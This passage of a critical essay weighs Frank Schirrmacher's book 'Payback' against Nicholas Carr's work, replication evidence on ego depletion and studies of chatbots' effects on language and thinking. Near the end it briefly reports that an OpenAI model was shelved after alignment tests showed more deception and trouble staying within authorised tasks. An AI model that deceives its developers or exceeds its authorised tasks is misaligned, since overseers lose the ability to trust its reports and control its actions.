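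Two of the replies addressed the mood of the argument more than its details. Pinker described diners who pull out their phones to settle who starred in a film and discover how often they misremember. He thought fact-checking had probably never been so common. To correct for nostalgia, he suggested imagining that Wikipedia was old and somebody had just invented the printed encyclopedia, which costs thousands of dollars, covers only academic topics and doesn't change until the owner buys a new set. This is a strong point about access to facts, and Schirrmacher largely shares it, since his preface welcomes internet research in school-leaving exams, but it has less bearing on prediction.

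Jaron Lanier objected to combining the idea that people have no free will with the idea that the internet has powers beyond anyone's control. People made the internet, he wrote, and it contains only what they put in. He expected most people to reject modernity if it meant believing that computers exist and people don't. He therefore wanted Schirrmacher to drop the tone of inevitability. The 2011 preface, which discusses teaching intuition and tolerance of error, partly does so.

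### Carr's version

Carr published first, with an essay in the July/August 2008 issue of *The Atlantic*. On 1 August, Revierpassagen's *Macht uns das Internet dumm* (2008) said to German readers that his theses seemed plausible. *Payback* followed in November 2009 and Carr's book *The Shallows* in 2010. Schirrmacher's publisher, Blessing, issued the German translation of Carr's book.

Schirrmacher's and Carr's openings are strikingly alike. Carr writes that his concentration drifts after two or three pages and that someone or something seems to have been tinkering with his brain. He quotes a pathologist who can no longer read *War and Peace*, and Schirrmacher mentions an editor who has given up nineteenth-century novels. Both then discuss Taylor, the adaptable brain and the reading researcher Maryanne Wolf. The freely readable opening pages of *Payback* don't mention Carr in either edition.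 Peters doesn't list him as a source either, but names only some of the book's 172 sources, so the notes may still cite him. The overlap alone proves little, because Jackson's and Wolf's books were available to both men.

Wolf argues that nobody is born with a brain for reading. Children have to link brain regions that evolved for other purposes, and the links depend on what they read, so readers of Chinese characters develop different circuits from readers of an alphabet. Carr infers that using the internet will form different circuits too, and he shares Wolf's fear that people who skim online become "mere decoders of information". Schirrmacher also claims that "delay neurons" give the reader time to reflect, and that the real-time internet will leave them without a function (p. 38). He seems to confuse two timescales, since delays between neurons last milliseconds, far too short for a reader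 to reflect on anything.

The brain's adaptability supports Schirrmacher's and Carr's claims less than they suggest. All learning changes the brain, including learning to play the ukulele, so a physical change doesn't by itself indicate damage. And if the brain adapts so readily to the internet, it should be able to adapt back.

As evidence of skimming, Carr cites a University College London study of the computer logs of two research sites, which found that visitors typically read a page or two before moving on. But scholars also leaf through printed journals, and nobody had kept logs of that for comparison. A better test came in 2018, when Pablo Delgado and colleagues combined 54 studies in which people read comparable texts on paper or on a screen. Readers understood the paper versions slightly better, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference was larger under time pressure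 and absent for purely narrative texts. This gives some support to Carr's claim that the medium affects reading, but little support where novels such as *War and Peace* are concerned. It also doesn't show that reading on screens makes people worse at reading on paper.

Carr was more open about the gaps in the evidence. He wrote that anecdotes don't prove much and that long-term experiments were still lacking, and he invited readers to be sceptical of his scepticism. He recalled Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful, and thought Socrates was right about this effect but failed to foresee writing's benefits.

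Carr and Schirrmacher differ mainly in what they fear. Carr, following the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, focuses on how a medium delivers information. His example is the mechanical clock, which led people to eat and sleep by the hour rather than by their senses. He argues that the internet surrounds every text with links and interruptions, which deprives people of the quiet in which they make their own associations. Schirrmacher worries more about people being predicted and about who uses the predictions.

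The exchange on Edge brought Carr and Schirrmacher closer. Carr replied that ideas would have to be short to survive among distracted readers, that ambiguity would disappear, and that the comparison of brain and computer would then become self-fulfilling: "To keep up with our computers, we have to think like our computers." He took up Schirrmacher's subject in *The informavore in its cage*, a post on the blog Rough Type. He wrote that as companies mine the web's "database of intentions" more deeply, it may become harder to tell whether an intention is one's own or has been implanted. He quoted Bargh at length and without reservation, so the weakness of the priming research affects his argument too.

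Schirrmacher and Carr still disagreed about responsibility. Schirrmacher's subtitle says that the information age forces people to do what they don't want to do, whereas Carr ended his reply by saying that if people are turning into informavores, it is probably because they want to.

Lucas, in *The Critical Net Critic*, describes *The Shallows* as a book-length extension of Carr's 2008 essay. In the book, Carr returns to the subject of the medium, opening with McLuhan's prophecy that electric media would dissolve the linear mind, and adds a good deal of neuroscience. The media theorist Geert Lovink saw this as part of a "neurological turn" among critics of the internet. Diagonal Thoughts' piece *The Shallows* quotes his remark that these critics "cleverly exploit" a public obsession with the brain, a criticism that fits *Payback* at least as well.

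In *Superbloom* (2025), Carr turned from the solitary reader to social life. He argues that more communication doesn't bring more understanding, and that social media set people against one another because they learn too much about each other too fast. He doubts that regulation can still undo this and puts his hope in individuals who choose to keep their distance. This brings him closer to Schirrmacher's interest in society and to his remedy, which also begins with the individual.

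### Evidence from chatbots

To test whether people take on a machine's habits, researchers need a habit that the machine has and people lack, and measurements of people from before and after the machine arrives. Neither Schirrmacher nor Carr had such a case. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, provided one, because its early versions used certain words, such as "delve", unusually often.

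Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, looked for these words in speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's text. The expanded 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts that the researchers had screened for unscripted conversation. They compared each word with a combination of other words that ChatGPT didn't favour and whose use had followed the same course before its release. Thirteen to eighteen months after the release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts about 44 per cent more often than expected from this comparison. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

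The researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

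This is good evidence that people pick up a machine's language without knowing it. The process is rather ordinary, since the effect was about as large as in studies of people talking to each other. The experiment lasted one session, and the podcasts covered only English-speaking hosts and their guests. Saying "delve" is also very different from thinking like a computer. In science and technology podcasts, the trend later reversed, and use of the word fell 15 per cent below the comparison. The researchers suspect that speakers dropped it once it became known as a sign of AI, although newer versions of ChatGPT also used it less. If they are right about the speakers, Lanier had reason to object to the tone of inevitability.

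Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) studied thinking more directly in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain waves over three sessions. The more help people had, the weaker the connectivity between regions of their brains. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them poorly. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched between using ChatGPT and writing alone. The former ChatGPT users, now writing alone, remained less engaged, and the researchers called the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

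The results of the first three sessions are unsurprising, because people who do less of the work should show less brain activity and remember less of the text. Only the fourth session tests for lasting change, and it had very few participants. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the people who had never used tools had already done so three times, so lack of practice could explain the gap between the groups. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading in their comment on the paper, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports similar warnings from other scientists.

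*PAUSE* (2026) summarises a much larger study of 3.2 million interactions with a teaching program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem a chatbot can solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. They apparently skipped practice they would have learned from, which explains the lower scores more simply than a change in how they think.

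*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) describes how such a loss could feed on itself. Students who repeatedly hand over their work would become less able to do it alone, and so hand over more. This cycle is still a hypothesis. The evidence comes from a survey, which covered 299 students according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), and researchers would have to follow the same students for years to see whether their abilities decline. More senior students were not automatically more careful users, which counts against the idea that people grow out of the problem.

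## The proposals for regaining control over one's thinking

Most of Schirrmacher's remedies follow from the idea that people should strengthen the abilities that computers lack. In Peters's summary, he recommends training the will, slowing down, tolerating uncertainty, changing perspective, trusting rules of thumb, reading books and meditating. Much of this is common sense, but Schirrmacher supports it with psychology that was fashionable in 2009, some of which has held up poorly.

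### The muscle of self-control

Schirrmacher says that constantly sorting messages and worrying about missed ones "hollows us out" (p. 163), and that exhausted people then take the easy option. He compares them to heavy television viewers who come to avoid demanding films. Just as "all you can eat" harms the body, he writes, "all you can read" harms the mind (p. 169). He recommends self-control "in the decisive moments" (p. 166). Exhausted people have run out of it, but he regards it as a muscle (p. 172), which tires with use and grows with training.

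This is the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs out with use. Baumeister compared self-control to a muscle. The second part's opening chapter, "The Scent That Paralyses Willpower", almost certainly alludes to his best-known experiment.

In 1998 Baumeister and three colleagues had 67 students skip a meal and come to a laboratory that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some students had to eat radishes and leave the cookies alone, others could eat the cookies, and a third group saw no food. The researchers then timed how long the students worked on unsolvable tracing puzzles before giving up. The radish eaters lasted about 8 minutes, the cookie eaters 19 and the third group 21. Baumeister concluded that resisting the cookies had used up something the students needed for the puzzles.

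In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of Baumeister's theory of ego depletion and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Hagger then coordinated 23 laboratories that ran the same two computer tasks with 2,141 participants. In 2016 they reported an effect of 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Baumeister objected that the first task didn't tax self-control properly. Kathleen Vohs, a longtime collaborator of his, led another attempt with two different procedures, 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. In 2021 her team reported an effect of 0.06 and calculated that the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the modest one they had expected. When they included the participants they had originally excluded, the effect became statistically significant, but at 0.08 it was still far too small to explain why someone can't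 finish a novel.

Neither replication project used cookies, but if the theory is right, any real act of self-control should deplete willpower. People feel tired after a day of messages, but the replications give little reason to think they have used up a reserve of willpower.

Training could still work even if the theory behind it is wrong. In 2017, Malte Friese and colleagues combined 33 studies in which people practised self-control, for instance by using their weaker hand for everyday tasks. The average benefit was 0.30 standard deviations, or between 0.13 and 0.24 after corrections for missing studies. Training seems to help a little, but avoiding temptation may be more useful than resisting it. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht followed students through a semester and found that those who met fewer temptations came closer to their goals, while effortful resistance made little difference.

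One reader of the extract in *Der Spiegel* decided on his own to set his office e-mail to update every fifteen minutes instead of every two, and said he had worked more calmly since. He described the change in *Zuerst einmal Dank für die Rezension*, a discussion that the programmer steppenhund (2009) started under a blogger's review of the book. Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn tested a similar change in 2015 with 124 adults, who felt less stressed in a week when they checked their e-mail only about three times a day. Changing a setting takes one act of will, rather than one for each message ignored.

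### Mindfulness, perspective and uncertainty

Schirrmacher also objects to the way computers sort the world into ready-made categories, in which "we are kept prisoner" (p. 180). In response, he proposes mindfulness as the Harvard psychologist Ellen Langer understands it, an active attention to what is new or uncertain. This kind of mindfulness does not require meditation, though he recommends meditation as well.

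In an experiment published in 1987, Langer and Alison Piper told some participants that an unfamiliar rubber object *was* a dog's chew toy and others that it *could be* one. When the experimenter later needed an eraser, people who had heard "could be" were more likely to think of using the object. The definite label had discouraged people from considering other uses. Schirrmacher concludes that uncertainty makes people more intelligent and inventive, but experiments of this kind are limited evidence for such a general claim.

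Schirrmacher also wants people to change perspective deliberately, because rankings by popularity give them an unearned sense of security (p. 187). He holds that human behaviour can't be calculated, because the brain is a source of ambiguity, imagination and freedom (p. 204). People now read statistics about themselves, and he thinks they should learn to read their own lives as well (p. 205). His claim about behaviour seems to conflict with the first part of the book, where companies calculate it all too well. He could have reconciled the two by saying that predictions are good for large groups but often wrong about a particular person.

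The chapter title "We Are Blind to What We Do Not Expect" describes a well-established finding. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a video of a ball game, and about half of them missed a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. But knowing this probably does not help much. In 2010 Simons showed a new version to people who had heard of the gorilla. They all spotted it because they expected it, but they were no better than others at noticing that the curtain changed colour and a player left.

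Langer's most striking evidence is the study that gives the chapter "The Counter-Clockwise Experiment" its name. In 1979 she and her students took two groups of about eight elderly men to a former monastery in New Hampshire for five days each. One group lived as if it were 1959, with the magazines and broadcasts of that year, and talked about it in the present tense. The other group only reminisced. Both groups improved in hearing, memory and grip strength. The first group gained more in flexibility and dexterity, and 63 per cent of its members did better on an intelligence test, against 44 per cent of the second group, a difference of one or two men in groups this small.

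Langer published the results in 1990 as a chapter in a book she co-edited, not in a scientific journal. The BBC repeated the idea in 2010 with six elderly celebrities, but without a control group. In 2019 Francesco Pagnini, Langer and colleagues published a plan for a randomised trial with 90 Italians over 75, divided into three groups. A trial like that could settle the matter, which the original study can't. Even taken at face value, the original study gives little support to a remedy based on the individual's own effort, because the men's perspective changed through Langer's refurnishing of the building, not through their own effort.

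### Rules of thumb and the teaching of judgement

In the interview on Edge, Schirrmacher calls Gigerenzer avant-garde because he teaches heuristics, simple rules of thumb for deciding with little information. Schirrmacher says technology is causing an "amputation of heuristics" that began with the pocket calculator, and that people will lose many more such rules as Google and other systems take over the work.

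This remedy has held up better than self-control. A simple rule can predict better than a complicated program when the world keeps changing, because the program has learned patterns from the past that no longer apply. Google once used people's searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were due to flu. In 2022 Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and two colleagues compared Google's estimates with those of a rule that repeated the latest figure doctors had reported, and the rule made smaller errors.

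Schirrmacher also praises intuition and gut instinct because statistics can't capture them (p. 205). Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed in 2009 that people should trust it only where their surroundings are regular and they get prompt feedback on their mistakes. Firefighters often have both, but someone choosing among forty headlines rarely finds out how useful the other thirty-nine would have been. Clicking on the top search result is also a rule of thumb, so people need some way to tell good rules from bad ones. Gigerenzer returned to the subject in *Klick*, a book on how to keep control and make good decisions in a digital world. When Kreye (2021) asked him whether digital technology had already changed people, he said it definitely had.

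Schirrmacher's model for schools and universities is the American anthropologist Michael Wesch, who had studied how the introduction of writing changed a culture in New Guinea. Wesch saw his students caught between stale lectures and modern media. In his classes, the computer supplied the information and the students judged it together in learning groups, so that the judgement took place "in their own head" (p. 209).

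In the 2011 preface, Schirrmacher approves of countries that let pupils search the internet in their school-leaving exams, such as Denmark, which had begun a trial in 2009. He argues that anyone can look up the height of the Zugspitze or the length of the Nile, so schools should teach pupils to recognise which information is important and which is true. He doesn't want to abolish learning by heart, but expects it to become something like jogging, an almost therapeutic exercise that keeps the brain fit.

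Schools can teach at least part of this. In a 2022 study by Sam Wineburg and colleagues, high-school pupils had six lessons in a habit of professional fact-checkers, who leave an unfamiliar website to look up what others say about it before reading on. The pupils became better at judging sources than a comparison group. But Schirrmacher underrates the value of knowing facts. In 1988 Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie found that poor readers who knew a lot about baseball understood a text about a game better than good readers who knew little. Similarly, a pupil who doesn't know roughly how long rivers are won't notice if the length a website gives for the Nile is ten times too high.

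His remaining proposal, in the interview, is that newspapers should review software. He says that Shakespeare and Kafka translated society into literature, and that somebody now has to translate software. His own arts pages reviewed books about science and technology, but not the programs that, in his view, write people's lives. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff gave the idea some support in his reply, complaining that people accept new technologies with little understanding of how they were programmed.

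Schirrmacher admits that Google won't show anyone its code, but reporters can learn a lot about a program without seeing its code. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica compared a program's predictions about more than 7,000 people arrested in Florida with what they did over the next two years. Among those who were not charged with a new crime, the program had rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The program's maker disputed the analysis, and researchers have argued ever since about what fairness would require. A good review of a program should achieve this, and such reviews are probably Schirrmacher's most practical suggestion.

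### Why he would not switch off

Schirrmacher does not propose going offline. He writes in the preface that he doesn't want to return to the days of phone boxes and telegrams. In the opening chapter he says that switching off the screen is no escape, because everybody else goes on typing, even during phone calls, and that being cut off from the internet would be like the end of a relationship for him.

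These are good reasons not to give up computers, but there are options between giving them up and training one's will. Noah Castelo and colleagues tested one in a trial published in 2025. They asked 467 people to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and participants could use the internet on a computer. Half started at once, and the rest started two weeks later and served as a comparison group. Average phone use fell from more than five hours a day to under three. Participants felt better, and their scores on a test of sustained attention improved by about as much as people normally lose in ten years of ageing. More than nine in ten improved on at least one of the three main outcomes, although with three outcomes some people would do so by chance.

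The participants had volunteered and knew what the trial was about, so their hopes may have raised their scores, especially for mood. When Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten studies of temporary breaks from social media that same year, they found no clear effect on mood or life satisfaction. Still, the attention result bears directly on Schirrmacher's complaint, and it suggests that he dismissed switching off too quickly and that much of the damage is reversible.

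Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block running for at least ten of the fourteen days, even though they had signed up for it and had an app to help them. Few readers seem likely to manage more with willpower alone.

### Who has to change

Schirrmacher observes that overloaded computer users blame themselves, but his remedy asks them to train harder. An employee who tries this and still can't keep up with her messages has another reason to blame herself.

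Several critics found fault with these proposals. Eckhard Fuhr wrote in *Die Welt* that Schirrmacher "gives the apocalyptical horse its head" and then ropes it in to rejoin the parade. This is a fair description of the book, in which twenty chapters of catastrophe lead to advice about mindfulness. Sascha Lobo's charge of resignation is less fair, since a resigned author wouldn't have written the second part. But the headline of Lobo's article, "The Threatened Elite", points to a real weakness. Peters, who admires the book, also suspects that its hopes rest on a select, educated public. A call-centre worker, for example, can't put off answering e-mail until tomorrow the way a newspaper publisher can.

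Gregor Keuschnig, the blogger whose review started the discussion with steppenhund, pressed the point hardest. He thought the changes Schirrmacher described were irreversible and that it was naive to answer them with a plea for human error. He also questioned whom the advice would help, since people who go for a walk when their head is full don't need it, and those who don't go won't listen, just as a keen driver won't walk 300 metres to the baker's. Keuschnig considered media literacy the key, meaning knowing that a search engine, like a newspaper or a bookseller, selects by its own criteria. He found almost nothing about this in the book, though he conceded that Schirrmacher probably hadn't meant it as a guide. This criticism fits the book better than the preface and the interview, which propose exams with internet access and reviews of software, both ways of teaching media literacy.

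steppenhund considered the contradiction between fate and freedom the book's strength. Yet he also supplied an argument against the plea for error. Chess players used to confuse computers by leaving the well-known openings. By 2009, he wrote, he could play as unpredictably as he liked and the machine would punish every mistake.

Schirrmacher's best defence is that he doesn't leave everything to the individual. In the preface he calls for changes in schools, work and private life, where people should throw out the ballast of pre-digital times. In the interview he expects the new German government to try to prevent the worst effects on workplaces, and he takes the Pirate Party, which had just won two per cent of the vote, as a sign that the subject had reached politics. In his reply, Gigerenzer calls for a psychology that "goes beyond the individual" and studies how people adapt to their tools.

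The defence works for schools, but Schirrmacher names no measure that an employer or a government could adopt for working life. Volkswagen adopted one in 2011 that did not require employees to train themselves, when it agreed with its works council to stop sending e-mails to some employees' phones outside working hours. The conference held in Schirrmacher's memory stayed closer to his emphasis, at least in the title of the resulting book, which Kreye gives as *Reclaim Autonomy: Self-Empowerment in the Digital World Order*.

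### What computers lack

Creativity is the easiest to check of the qualities that Schirrmacher thinks computers lack and ought to envy. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis, and a computer has checked it line by line.

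Whether this counts as creative depends on the definition, as Keuschnig and steppenhund had already recognised. Another commenter defined creativity as combining existing knowledge into new knowledge, and the proof clearly meets that standard. Keuschnig thought that creativity required an autonomous subject, so no proof, however original, could show that a machine was creative. But this does little to support Schirrmacher's advice. He recommended creativity as something in which people could outdo the computer, so his advice depends on what the computer can produce. steppenhund had guessed that it would take sixty years, give or take twenty, before ordinary people could imagine that creativity was not the computer's limit, but it took about seventeen.

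The advice is still worth following for the exercise. Schirrmacher expected people to learn poems for the same reason they jog, and people don't give up jogging because cars are faster. A commenter named Phorkyas made a similar point about chess, saying that computers had beaten people but games between people had, if anything, become more interesting.

Schirrmacher also assumes that no computer will manipulate people of its own accord, though the people, organisations and states who run it may. This is still a sound warning about companies and governments, but the claim about machines has become doubtful. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*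 (September 2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

These tests don't show that the model had wishes of its own, so Schirrmacher could keep the words "of its own accord". But OpenAI, which ran the model, didn't want it to deceive anyone, so his advice to watch the people behind the machine would not have been enough here.
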